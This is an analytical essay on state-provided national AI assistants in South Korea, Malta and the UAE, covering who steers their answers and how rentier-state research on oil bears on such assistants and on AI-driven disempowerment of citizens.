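# Whose Values Does a Government-Provided National AI Assistant Serve?

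## What a government-provided assistant is, and which countries have one

South Korea plans to open an AI assistant to its whole population of about 52 million on 15 December 2026. The programme's English name is AI for All. Three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, will run it. SK Telecom and KT are telephone companies, and Kakao owns KakaoTalk, a messaging app that almost everyone in the country uses. The state is supplying computer chips this year and will pay part of the companies' costs from 2027.

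AI for All is a national assistant, meaning a general-purpose AI chatbot or agent that a government pays for, commissions or distributes to its population. A chatbot answers questions, and an agent also carries out tasks, such as filing an application. Malta has had a different kind of national assistant since May 2026, when its government began giving out subscriptions to ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. The United Arab Emirates is often listed as having a national assistant too, partly because of an incorrect claim.

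People will ask these assistants about tax bills and chest pains, and also about elections, religion and the government that provides the service. Most questions have an answer that would satisfy everyone involved, but on some they would want different answers, and not all of them can get the one they prefer.

### South Korea's AI for All

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) announced the programme on 13 July 2026. Koh (2026), in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* on the government's website, wrote that it aims to reduce reliance on foreign AI and narrow the gap between people who are at ease with digital services and people who are not. Koh noted that foreign companies strictly limit their free versions and can raise prices or end a service at will. The programme runs through 2030, according to Stan (2026),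 in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*. President Lee Jae-myung's single term ends in June 2030, so a successor should inherit the programme's last months.

Operators must meet two quotas, according to *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026). At least half of the AI models in a service must be Korean foundation models, which are large general models that Korean developers trained independently. Each operator must also send at least 30 percent of its model usage to Korean models from other companies. The line-ups listed in August in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026) were all Korean, although the quotas leave considerable room for foreign AI. SK Telecom will rely mainly on its own A.X K2 and add models from Upstage, Motif Technologies and LG. KT combines its Mi:dm with models from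 Upstage and Motif. Kakao uses its own Kanana and LG's EXAONE family. Each service will therefore draw on several developers' work, and the company that made the model may differ from one answer to the next.

The ministry picked its three operators from six applicants. Naver, the largest mobile platform in the country, did not apply. Nam reported that Naver's worries included having to use other companies' models, the tight schedule and the low return on the investment.

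The hardware is 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips for all three groups together. Nam's July article contains a useful estimate of what such a supply can carry. One B200 produces about 10,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or a piece of one) when it runs Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Suppose that each person asks four questions a day and gets 500 tokens per answer, and that peak demand is six times the average. Then 256 chips can serve

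256 × 10,000 × 86,400 ÷ 6 ÷ (4 × 500) ≈ 18.4 million people a day,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Doubling the chips gives about 37 million. The government estimates that 23 million Koreans use generative AI at all, most of them through foreign services, so this looks like plenty. But A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, almost ten times as many as Llama 3.3, and larger models generally serve fewer people per chip. Long conversations and agents would eat further into the margin.

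Whether the service will stay free is less settled than its launch date. At a cabinet meeting on 1 December, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, presented the lack of a fee as the service's chief advantage, and President Lee disagreed. Lee argued that people undervalue free things, according to 최 (2026) in *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*. Lee would rather have users pay something, even if they get it back in local currency, a kind of voucher for spending close to home. Lee also suggested giving citizens coupons and letting the companies compete for them, arguing that a company on a fixed subsidy has no reason to try hard. Lee floated a "data dividend" as well, which would reward users who share records of how they use the service. The next day, Bae again said the services would be free, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched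 on Dec. 15* (2026). The disagreement was unresolved as of 5 December.

State support is meant to end eventually. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, said the government would carry the early risk and leave once the market can sustain itself, as 최 (2026) reported in July in *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장”*. 최 and 윤 (2026) pointed out in *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* that how the companies will then make money is still unresolved. This matters to whose values the assistants serve, because a company that has to make money from its assistant has a financial interest in what the assistant says.

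The three services differ mostly in how people reach them:

- SK Telecom's A-dot All (에이닷올) works by ordinary phone call and text message, with no app to install, which should suit older people. 최 and 윤 list plans for it to issue 83 kinds of official certificate and to ring shops and public offices on a user's behalf.
- KT's Ieum Cube (이음큐브) will be available on television and through the web portal Daum. It connects to the shopping sites Danawa and Musinsa and to the property platform Zigbang, and KT wants it to tell people about public benefits before they ask.
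- Kakao's Toktok Baksa (톡톡박사, roughly "Dr. Toktok") sits inside KakaoTalk, which has 49 million users according to 박 (2026), in *SKT '수요'·KT '이음'·카카오 '편리'…모두의 AI 개발 시동*.

Every screen will show the government's brand next to the company's. According to *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시* (김, 2026), the purpose is to publicize the government's AI policy while keeping the companies distinct. This is a small detail, but it lets users who get a helpful answer credit the government as well as the company.

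Ministries are connecting their own services to the assistant, 31 this year and 15 next year. 김 (2026), in *李대통령 "모두의 AI 무료 제공 반대"…데이터 배당 제안*, mentioned tax advice, health management, patent searches and a system for spotting children and teenagers in crisis. According to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026), Bae told the cabinet that the assistant will also detect where users are and offer services to match. General chat comes first, and most of the specialised agents follow in 2027.

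Bae's figure for quality needs some caution, because the two accounts of it differ and neither names the test behind it. 김 reports that the Korean services have reached more than 90 percent of the performance of paid services, while AsiaOne, citing Reuters, puts the figure at almost 90 percent of some foreign ones. *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는* (김, 2026) reports that the government scheduled a first, closed-door inspection of the trial versions for 16 October. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weak points, is also at work before the launch.

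### Buying, commissioning and adapting

A government can commission a domestic assistant for its people, as South Korea did. Saudi Arabia's Humain Chat, from a company owned by the state's investment fund, is similar. A government can also buy subscriptions to an existing product or have a foreign company adapt its model for official use.

Malta bought its people access to ChatGPT under an agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 16 May. Anyone who completes a University of Malta course on what AI can and cannot do and how to use it responsibly gets a free year of ChatGPT Plus, which normally costs 20 dollars a month. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority, a public body, manages the distribution. Residents and Maltese citizens abroad can enrol through the national online identity system, according to The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT*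 (2026). Neither side has disclosed what the government pays. At the list price, a year for each of Malta's roughly 540,000 people would cost about 130 million dollars, but The Next Web presumed a steep discount, which seems right. OpenAI has a commercial reason to offer one, because people who would never have bought a subscription may keep it after the free year.

OpenAI described the partnership as "tailored to Malta's needs" and named the course and the national programme around it as the local parts. Its announcement does not mention a Maltese version of the model, so people who complete the course appear to get the same ChatGPT Plus as paying customers elsewhere.

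The United Arab Emirates is the case people most often get wrong. In May 2025 a number of outlets reported that every resident would receive ChatGPT Plus for free. The reports seem to come from OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, which announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi and said the country would be the first "to enable ChatGPT nationwide". The announcement promises people "the ability to access" OpenAI's technology but does not mention Plus, a price or a free account. Khaleej Times, a Dubai newspaper, noted that the outlets cited no direct source, and heise's *ChatGPT Plus for everyone* distinguished nationwide access from a personal premium account. A year later, OpenAI called Malta's rollout of ChatGPT Plus to all citizens a world's first, which suggests the Emirates had not had one.

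The Emirati government does use OpenAI's technology for its own work, and OpenAI has worked on a separate version of ChatGPT for it. On 2 November 2026 Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, signed a series of agreements with the company after its crown prince met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (The National, *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education*, 2026). The four agreements cover government services, energy, investment and education (Free Press Journal, *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*). In a first pilot project, AI helps with regulatory checks on food imports, and officials keep the final decision on each application. The emirate's Department of Government Enablement wants AI agents to become part of its workforce and hopes to cut processing times from days to minutes (Essaid, *OpenAI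 deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, 2026).

This case stretches the definition of a national assistant, since officials use it to serve residents, who don't use it themselves. It still belongs in the comparison because adapting a foreign model gives a government some control over the model itself, unlike buying subscriptions.

| | Malta | South Korea | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
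| Form | Bought subscription | Commissioned domestic service | Foreign model fine-tuned for government use |
| Who pays | Terms undisclosed; nothing for the user | State gives chips in 2026 and part of the costs from 2027; operators invest too; a user fee is under discussion | Unclear |
| Who is eligible | Residents, and citizens abroad, after a course | Everyone in the country | Government bodies |
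| How long | One year per person | Through 2030 | Unclear |
| Who runs it | OpenAI; a Maltese authority distributes access | Groups under SK Telecom, KT and Kakao | OpenAI and government departments |

### How developers make and steer a chatbot

A chatbot is built in stages, and having "a say over the model" can mean influencing its answers at any of them.

An assistant begins as a base model, a neural network that a developer trains to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, written p(next token | text so far), and training adjusts its parameters until the tokens that actually came next get high probabilities. To write, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A base model is good at continuing a document but rather poor at being helpful. Given a question,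 it may continue with five more, as in an exam. Its continuations also reflect the text it was trained on. If most of the Korean text about an event comes from one side, they will lean that way before anyone decides what the assistant should say.

The developer then post-trains the base model, which means training it further to shape how it answers and what it declines. This typically starts with sample conversations that show good answers. Next, human raters, or another model with a list of written principles, compare several answers to the same question, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Fine-tuning usually means a smaller round of this for one purpose or customer. The results are stored in the model's parameters, so nobody can read them as a list of rules.

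The system prompt is much simpler. It is about a page of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user writes anything, such as "be polite", "answer in Korean" or "send tax questions to the tax service". The operator can rewrite it in an afternoon, and users normally do not see it.

An output filter is separate software that checks the model's answer before it reaches the user and can block or replace it, even if the answer is good.

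A user might ask a national assistant for the strongest criticisms of the government's housing policy. The base model supplies the criticisms that were common in its training text. Post-training may have taught it to state these frankly or to obscure them with official replies. The system prompt could instruct it to avoid party politics, and a filter could detect the minister's name and replace the answer with a stock apology. If the assistant looks things up, someone has also chosen which sources it searches.

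A refusal is an answer that declines a request, and a false refusal is one that declines a request the applicable rules would have allowed. Users can see a refusal, but they usually cannot tell whether post-training, the system prompt or a filter produced it. Slant is a systematic tilt in what an answer includes, omits or favours. It can occur without a refusal, and a reader who does not already know the subject is unlikely to notice it.

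All of these tools also help with localization, which means adapting a model or product to one country's language, law, customs or politics. Much of this is plainly welcome. A Korean pensioner should get correct honorifics and the right form for a housing benefit. But the same round of fine-tuning that improves the honorifics can also change what the model writes about a president, and outsiders see only one update.

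### A test for whose values an assistant serves

Nearly every provider uses some version of the phrase "serving someone's values", which is vague. In a stricter sense, an assistant serves the party whose preference its answers follow when the government, the user and the company want different answers. When all three want the same answer, such as the correct opening hours of the tax office, that answer doesn't show which of them the assistant serves.

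Five parties matter:

- the ruling government, meaning the people in office, as distinct from the state or the law;
- the individual user who asks;
- the cultural majority, whose customs and beliefs may differ from the user's and from the government's;
- the vendor, the company that supplies the model or runs the service;
- the vendor's home government.

A user, her government, the public, the company and the company's home government can all want different answers to the same question. Maltese law, for example, allows abortion only when the pregnancy puts the woman's life in danger. Suppose a woman in Malta who has finished the university course asks her free ChatGPT Plus for the addresses of clinics abroad that would end a pregnancy. Her government might prefer that a service carrying its name did not provide them. Most of her neighbours may have firm opinions, which need not match the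 government's. OpenAI has usage rules and a reputation to protect, and whichever administration governs the US has a position on abortion and some power over American companies.

In South Korea the list is shorter, because the vendors' home government is South Korea's own. That is much of the appeal for President Lee. According to AsiaOne, he told the cabinet that "our data should be managed by us, utilised by us" and cited a breach involving Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. A Korean who worries about American companies or American politics has reason to agree. But one who worries about the current or a future government in Seoul could prefer a foreign vendor, because that government cannot simply instruct it. Which worry deserves more weight depends on the country and on who is in power, so knowing that an assistant is domestic does not settle whose values it serves.

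Most conflicts will be about more everyday matters than abortion. Someone looking for a flat through KT's assistant wants the best flat, but KT's partner Zigbang has flats to advertise. Someone who asks how to contest a tax assessment may be using a tool that the tax authority helped build.

Researchers can make the test numerical by asking the assistant questions on which two parties, such as the government and the user, want different answers, and counting how often its answers match each side. The result is a separate share for each pair of parties and each subject, and an assistant could match users on medicine and the government on history. Some answers match neither side, and a user's preference can be hard to pin down, since a person may want flattery at the time and later be glad of the truth. An answer can also match the government's preference because the government happens to be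 right, or because the training text already leaned that way. Researchers can check for this by putting the same question to the same vendor's ordinary model, or to the version before the government's changes, and seeing whether the answer differs.

A high score for the government is not always a sign of wrongdoing. SK Telecom's assistant should refuse a user who asks for a certificate in another person's name, for example. The scoring is the same for elected governments, as in South Korea and Malta, and for hereditary rulers, as in the Emirates. If an elected government has its assistant play down a scandal in the month before a vote, the assistant is still counted as following the government's preference over the voter's.

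## The assistant as a benefit handed out by the state

A government that pays for an assistant may gain influence over its answers as well as people's goodwill, and people who feel well treated may not care much who decides the answers. Political scientists have studied this kind of exchange for more than fifty years, mostly in countries that depend on oil revenue. According to rentier-state theory, their best-known explanation, a government with enough income from abroad can stop taxing its people and hand out benefits instead, and the people then demand less of a say in government.

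The theory is a good place to start because researchers have tested most of its steps, but it does not fit this case exactly. Malta and South Korea do not depend on oil, and an AI assistant, unlike cheap petrol, can answer questions about an election.

### From outside income to political quiet

Economists use "rent" for income that comes from owning something scarce, such as land or an oil field, rather than from work or business risk. Mahdavy (1970), in *The Patterns and Problems of Economic Development in Rentier States*, a study largely of Iran, gave "rentier state" its present meaning: a state that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, made the definition stricter by setting four conditions:

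1. Rents dominate the economy. Every country has some.
2. The rents come from abroad. Rent that one citizen pays another cannot support a whole country, because someone at home has to earn the money first.
3. Few people produce the rents, and everyone else distributes or spends them.
4. The government is the main recipient.

The Arab oil states of the 1980s met all four conditions. By Beblawi's figures, oil supplied more than 90 percent of their budgets but employed only 2 to 3 percent of their workers.

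Gulf governments passed oil money on to their citizens in many ways. In the early 1950s the ruler of Kuwait, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, began buying land from notable families at prices that had little to do with its market value. Gulf governments later offered citizens public jobs, free schooling and free health care. During a stock-market boom, Kuwait reserved shares in new companies for every citizen, and those who did not want their shares made money from their citizenship by selling the right to buy them.

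Beblawi argued that people who pay almost no tax demand far less political participation. The argument draws on European history, where kings who needed money had to bargain with taxpayers and parliaments grew out of that bargaining, whereas a ruler with oil revenue does not need to bargain. Beblawi added that Gulf citizens received even ordinary public services partly as favours from a benevolent ruler, and it is harder to complain about a favour than about a service one has paid for.

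The political scientist John Waterbury found little evidence that taxation leads to representation in the Middle East, where heavy taxes had led to rural revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

### Testing the theory on oil

Nearly all Gulf governments have been authoritarian since independence, so the Gulf alone cannot show whether oil is the reason. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, looked at 113 states between 1971 and 1997 instead. Ross gave every government a score from 0, a complete autocracy, to 10, a full democracy, and estimated an equation that in outline reads

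score = a + b × oil + c × earlier score + other factors,

where "oil" means a country's fuel exports five years before, as a percentage of its economy, and "earlier score" is its democracy score at that time. The other factors include income per person, other mineral exports and the Muslim share of the population.

The estimate for b was −0.0346. A country whose oil figure was one standard deviation (14.1 points) higher would therefore score about half a point lower five years later (14.1 × 0.0346 ≈ 0.49). For countries as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, the loss was about 1.5 points.

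Oil harmed democracy more in poor countries than in rich ones. For a country of 20 million people that discovers oil worth 10 billion dollars a year, Ross's model predicts a loss of 0.93 points if income per person was 800 dollars before the discovery, but only 0.16 points if it was 8,000. Large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. Exports of food and other farm products did not harm democracy either. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of its revenue goes to private sellers rather than the state.

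Ross tested three explanations for the effect of oil:

- Under the rentier effect, low taxes and generous spending weaken demands for accountability, and a rich state can keep independent groups from forming.
- Under the repression effect, oil pays for soldiers and police.
- Under the modernization effect, oil makes a country richer without moving people into the skilled jobs that give workers confidence and bargaining power.

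If an explanation is right, adding a measure of it to the equation should shrink the estimated effect of oil on democracy. Adding the share of government revenue that comes from personal and corporate taxes shrank it by 17 percent. Adding government spending shrank it by 7 percent, and adding military spending shrank it by 6 percent. Adding the number of soldiers instead made it 7 percent larger. Schooling and city life, two standard signs of modernization, had no significant link with democracy. Even the tax result disappeared when Ross allowed two or three years for taxes to take effect. So the three explanations have some support, but most of the effect of oil remains unexplained.

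More seriously, Ross disclosed in a footnote that the oil result lost its statistical significance under country fixed effects, a method that in essence compares each country with itself over time. This removes the influence of anything lasting, such as geography or colonial history, that might make a country both oil-rich and undemocratic.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, based their challenge on this kind of comparison. Their data run from 1800 to 2006, and the main model covers 163 countries. They found no sign that oil harms democracy, and if anything a slight benefit. They also examined 53 resource-dependent countries individually. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in 8 countries and rise in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

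Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and argued that most of those two centuries could not reveal anything about oil. The theory is about governments with a large outside income, and few oil countries had one before the 1970s. No country produced 100 dollars' worth of oil per person, in constant dollars, before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments seized the companies' assets or forced better contracts on them. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments took 50 percent of oil profits in the early 1960s and 98 percent by 1974.

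Simple yearly rates show the difference between the two periods. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same yearly rate, 1.74 percent with oil and 1.67 percent without it. Between 1981 and 2002, the rate was 1.56 percent with oil and 3.70 percent without it. If the later rates held steady for 22 years, a country with oil would have a 29 percent chance of becoming democratic, and a country without oil would have a 56 percent chance.

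Andersen and Ross also objected to judging the 53 countries by their own past, because oil might have slowed their move toward democracy without stopping it. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more.

Their reply holds up fairly well. The effect after 1980 survives country fixed effects, and Lall, who used multiple imputation to fill in missing data, reached results that favour Andersen and Ross over Haber and Menaldo. But the effect is modest. A rise of 2,618 dollars in oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years, or by 4.7 points if the new period began in 1984 instead of 1980. Andersen and Ross also acknowledged that they could not prove the takeovers of oil companies were the cause. Ross's later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), claims more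 narrowly that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, not that it turns democracies into dictatorships.

### Governments that still have to please people

Herb (2005), in *No Representation without Taxation?*, raised a different doubt, about adjusting for income. Oil raises a country's measured income, and richer countries tend to be more democratic. A study that adjusts for income therefore holds an oil state to the demanding standard of countries that became equally rich through industry. Herb thought it fairer to compare the oil state with the poorer country it would have been without oil, and on that basis found no consistent evidence that rents make countries less democratic overall.

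The Gulf states also differ more than the theory would suggest. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates both have plenty of oil. Gray's *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States of the Gulf*, citing Herb's later work, points out that Kuwait has an assertive parliament while the United Arab Emirates has almost no democratic institutions.

Gray kept the basic theory but dropped the idea that oil frees a government from its people. Giacomo Luciani, who edited the 1987 collection *The Rentier State* with Beblawi, had claimed that such a government needs no economic policy, only a spending policy. Gray replied that Gulf governments have been planning decades ahead. Saudi Arabia's population roughly doubled after 1980 and its oil income per person never returned to its 1970s level, so the government had to create jobs that young Saudis would want. In what Gray calls late rentierism,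 rulers share no real power but pay attention to what people need. They open their economies selectively, keep the most important companies in state hands, and invest oil money abroad for the future through funds that also help make the government look thoughtful.

A national assistant fits this later version of the theory better than the original because it is useful, it looks modern, and a ruler can provide it without giving up any power. The Emirates' plan to put AI agents in government offices would suit a late rentier state well. But a government that has no oil and holds regular elections could want the same thing for the same reasons.

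Daoud argues in *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy* that the Gulf still relies on rents, though some scholars think it has moved beyond them entirely. Taxes there raise less than 5 percent of national output, compared with about 25 percent in advanced economies. Daoud also counts the income of sovereign wealth funds, the state investment funds that Gray described, as a new kind of rent, because it comes from abroad, takes little labour to earn and goes to the government. By that definition, profits from a stake in a foreign AI company would also be rent, so a Gulf state could one day rely partly on income from AI as it now relies on income from oil.

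### What benefits do to the people who receive them

The oil studies compare whole countries, so they cannot show whether receiving a benefit changes a person's political views. *Government Transfers and Political Support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2011) tested this in Uruguay, where the government paid cash to poor households between 2005 and 2007. Officials calculated a score for each household and paid those on one side of a cutoff. Families just above and just below the cutoff were otherwise nearly alike, so a difference in their politics was probably due to the payments. Families that received the payments were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one, and the effect persisted after the payments ended.

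Uruguay was a democracy that taxed its people, so a government doesn't need oil money to win support with a benefit. The researchers suggested that poorly informed voters had reasonably taken the payments as a sign of which politicians would look after them.

The lasting effect is relevant to Malta, where the free subscription runs for only one year. But a chatbot subscription is unlikely to have an effect close to 11 points, because the payments in Uruguay helped poor families to live, while many Maltese could have used an ordinary free chatbot anyway. The effect may be larger for someone whose assistant finds a housing benefit she had never heard of, as South Korea's services aim to do.

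*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) studied whether people watch a government less closely when its money does not come from them. Paler randomly assigned more than 1,800 people in a district on the Indonesian island of Java to think of the local government's revenue as either taxes or a windfall. Those in the tax group were more willing to monitor the budget and to take political action against the officials in power. Since everyone had the same government, the difference came from how they thought about the money.

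This gives some support to President Lee's wish to charge for AI for All, although his own reason was that people undervalue free things. Users who pay may examine the service more closely. A refund in local currency could weaken that effect if people remember the refund rather than the payment. But they would be paying SK Telecom, KT or Kakao, so they might complain about slow answers without asking what the ministry had required of the company.

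### How far an assistant resembles a subsidy

Of the traditional benefits of an oil state, subsidised fuel is probably the closest to a national AI assistant. Both are free or cheap, people use both almost every day, and a government can take credit for both, as South Korea will do for its assistant by putting its brand on every screen.

A government can also take either benefit away, although doing so to everyone at once is politically difficult. Oman planned an income tax for 2022 or 2023 and then stalled. Kuwait has been planning higher fuel prices for foreigners but not for citizens, according to Daoud. Once millions of people rely on an assistant, a government that wants to close it will face the same difficulty. Their dependence gives them some power over the government, at least if they can vote or protest.

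One person who loses access is in a much weaker position. A petrol station sells to whoever turns up, but an assistant needs an account, and in Malta people enrol through the national identity system. It is technically easy to suspend one user without affecting the others. Nothing suggests that Malta or South Korea plans to do this for political reasons. Still, someone who relies on an assistant to apply for benefits or manage an illness has more to lose than someone who occasionally asks it for recipes, and might become careful about what they type. Researchers have not yet measured whether users of national assistants hold back in this way.

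The harm from losing an account depends on what else the user loses with it. A user who can move her conversations and settings to another service loses a few hours. She loses much more if the assistant is also the only convenient way to deal with the tax office. Governments can avoid this dependence by keeping their ordinary websites and service counters open and letting people export their records.

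The vendor can also withdraw the benefit. Malta's government does not own ChatGPT and could not keep it running if OpenAI left. South Korea's ministry cited this risk as one reason for paying for domestic services.

#### Who pays

The comparison with oil states is weakest on funding. Neither Malta nor South Korea meets Beblawi's conditions, because both governments tax working people and use those taxes to pay for the public share of the assistant. By the logic of rentier-state theory and Paler's experiment, citizens of both countries should therefore watch the assistant closely. They can only do that if they know what it costs, and Malta has not disclosed its price. A taxpayer who sees "free" on the screen and no figure in the budget may well treat the assistant as a gift.

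The Emirates fit the theory much more closely, because rents pay for a large part of what the state does. The assistant would be one of many benefits there, so it would be hard to tell how much goodwill came from AI and how much from untaxed salaries.

#### A benefit that talks

Fuel subsidies can make people more content, but an assistant can answer their questions about politics, such as why a minister resigned. Researchers who study subsidies have had no reason to examine the effect of such answers, so their results cannot settle how much influence a government gains from them.

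Governments already care about what AI assistants say. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-4, an OpenAI model, said that ownership of the Dokdo islands was disputed between South Korea and Japan. South Korea governs the islands and denies that there is any dispute. The answer helped prompt Korean efforts to build models that present the national view. A Korean user might share that view, or might want to know what Japan claims and why. Goodwill could help the government promote its view, because people who find the assistant reliable on tax forms may also trust its answers about territory.

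What the assistant says can also work against the government that provides it. A good assistant can explain a budget, find a minister's earlier promises and help a tenant write a complaint. Ross suggests that an oil state may weaken independent groups by spending money on their members. An assistant could make such groups less necessary by helping people individually. Someone who would once have joined a tenants' association could quickly get a well-written letter instead. But the assistant could also do the association's paperwork, leaving its members more time to organise. The oil studies don't show which effect is more likely.

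#### What the vendor gets

A government that distributes oil money gives away something it owns, whereas one that buys an assistant for its citizens gives away a company's product. The vendor is then a second giver, with its own commercial reasons. A Maltese user who likes ChatGPT Plus may thank the government, OpenAI or both, and nobody has published figures on how people divide the credit.

The benefit can also leave people dependent on the vendor after the government stops paying. A household whose fuel subsidy ends can buy the same fuel from any station, but a student who has spent a year building up projects and habits in one chatbot has a reason to stay with it, and the company can then raise the price. In Malta, the government's course and subsidy would have started this relationship between user and company, though the government would have no direct part in it.

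### When citizens supply the resource

President Lee's proposed "data dividend" would reverse the usual exchange between state and citizen by rewarding users for sharing their usage records. Data fails most of Beblawi's conditions for a rentier state, although writers often call it "the new oil". Millions of South Korean users would produce it at home, and the companies that run the assistants would receive it first, though the government could demand a share.

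Data of this kind is more like the farm exports in Ross's study, which did not make countries less democratic. Farmers have some power because a government or merchant needs what they produce. Paying people for their data could likewise remind them that the assistant depends on them, and they might then expect a say in how it works.

The comparison with farmers overstates users' bargaining power. A farmer can usually sell a harvest to another buyer, and a company notices if a large farm stops selling. One person's chat records are worth very little to a company with millions of users, so no individual can bargain by withholding them. Users would need to organise, perhaps through a consumer group that negotiates terms for everyone who joins. Otherwise, the company or the state would set the dividend, and people could only accept or refuse it.

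The dividend is something like a small wage if SK Telecom pays its users out of its profits. If the state pays it from general taxes, citizens are collectively buying their own data for the companies, and people who never use the assistant help pay those who do. A government could still present this as generosity, much as Kuwait's rulers did with shares.

The dividend could also change the assistant's answers. Companies can use conversations in post-training to teach a model which answers people like, so the people who share the most would have the most influence over it. They would not be a random sample, because a small payment matters more to a student than to a surgeon. Someone who asks about debts, an abortion or a protest has good reason to keep the conversation private whatever the payment. The model would learn least from these users, even though the government, the company and the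 user are most likely to disagree about their questions. This is a prediction, since the dividend does not exist yet. Companies could reduce the risk by paying for a balanced sample instead of buying whatever people offer.

The coupons Lee suggested may do more for users, because companies would have to please users as well as the ministry. The government would still have considerable influence, since it would decide which companies may accept the coupons and what rules they must follow. But a user who disliked her assistant's evasive answers about the president could take her coupon to a competitor, if that competitor did not have to follow the same instructions.

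### Oil in writing about AI

Some researchers use oil states to think about what could happen if governments came to rely on AI instead of their citizens, which would be a larger change than free chatbots. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments respond to people partly because they need people's work and support, and could become less responsive as AI replaces both. Drago and Laine (2025) call a similar danger *The Intelligence Curse*, after the "resource curse" of oil-rich countries. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) apply the idea to taxes, and expect that a state that earns most of its income from taxing AI would lose its reason to look after its citizens.

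The argument has four steps, with very different amounts of evidence behind them.

The claim that AI will do most paid work is a forecast. Irwin and colleagues cite early signs that young workers in jobs exposed to AI have worse prospects, but they also say that mass unemployment is not inevitable.

**Governments come to depend on taxing AI.** This is also a forecast, although the arithmetic is simple once the first step has happened. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of the whole economy:

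maximum labour tax revenue = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, which includes AI systems, and ε reflects how strongly taxable work responds to taxes. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40 percent of income, the maximum is 0.6 ÷ 1.3, or about 46 percent of the economy. If capital instead receives 80 percent, the maximum falls to 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 18 percent. A government would then need other sources of money to keep spending as before.

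**A government that doesn't need its people's taxes gives them less say.** The oil studies provide direct evidence for this step in authoritarian states since about 1980, though the effect is modest. The evidence does not extend to established democracies such as Norway, and Andersen and Ross note that other studies find no average effect of oil on countries that are already democratic. AI could differ from oil because it might also replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation even an oil-rich ruler needs, but no country has yet tested this.

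The Gulf record suggests that rulers with large rents may look after their citizens rather well, even when they don't need them, while giving them little control. Beblawi found the Gulf's free or very cheap public services usually adequate and sometimes excellent. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. An excellent free assistant is therefore no reason to worry less about disempowerment, since good services and weak political rights have existed together in the Gulf for decades.

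To protect public budgets, Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models. Much like a sales tax, it would fall on consumers in the country where they use the AI. Those consumers would still be taxpayers with reason to complain, so the tax should not create the problem Irwin and colleagues fear, a state that relies on AI for its income. South Korea is beginning the opposite policy, in which the government pays for its people's tokens.

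Other states could meet Beblawi's conditions for a rentier state through AI. One is the home country of a company that sells AI worldwide with a small workforce, if its government took a large part of the profits. Another is a state whose wealth fund owns much of such a company. Both would receive money from abroad that few of their citizens had worked for. Malta, as a customer, would send money abroad, like a country that imports oil.

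"Sovereign AI" is a loose term for AI that a country controls itself. Companies now sell this control as a product, in the form of data centres, cloud services and language models. Yew and colleagues compare sovereign AI to the twentieth-century oil concessions that gave American and British companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. In both cases a government hoped for growth and national strength, and a foreign company held much of the technical control.

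They also admit the comparison is imperfect. Oil companies paid governments for access to something in the ground, whereas AI companies ask governments to pay them. Oil exists only in certain places, but any country could in principle build AI. These differences leave a buyer like Malta in a worse bargaining position than the old oil states. Those states could seize the wells when they grew tired of the companies, but Malta has no equivalent option because OpenAI controls the model.

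South Korea controls more of its assistant, because the companies and most of the models are Korean, although the models run on American chips. But the history of oil gives its citizens a reason to be cautious about national control. When governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s, they gained money and power that foreign companies had held, and Andersen and Ross conclude that this helped autocrats resist the spread of democracy in the following decades. The same result is unlikely in South Korea, which is a democracy and pays for its assistant largely from taxes and company investment. Still, replacing foreign control of an assistant with national control benefits the government and its chosen companies first, and users get a share of that control only if the rules of the service provide one.

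## How governments control information, and what an assistant changes

A government with influence over an assistant could use it to keep information from people or to watch them. Both would count as digital authoritarianism, the use of digital technology to watch, censor or steer a population. Nearly all the research on this predates AI assistants, and much of it is about China. But it shows that a government needs little force to keep most people away from a subject, and an elected government could use many of the same methods.

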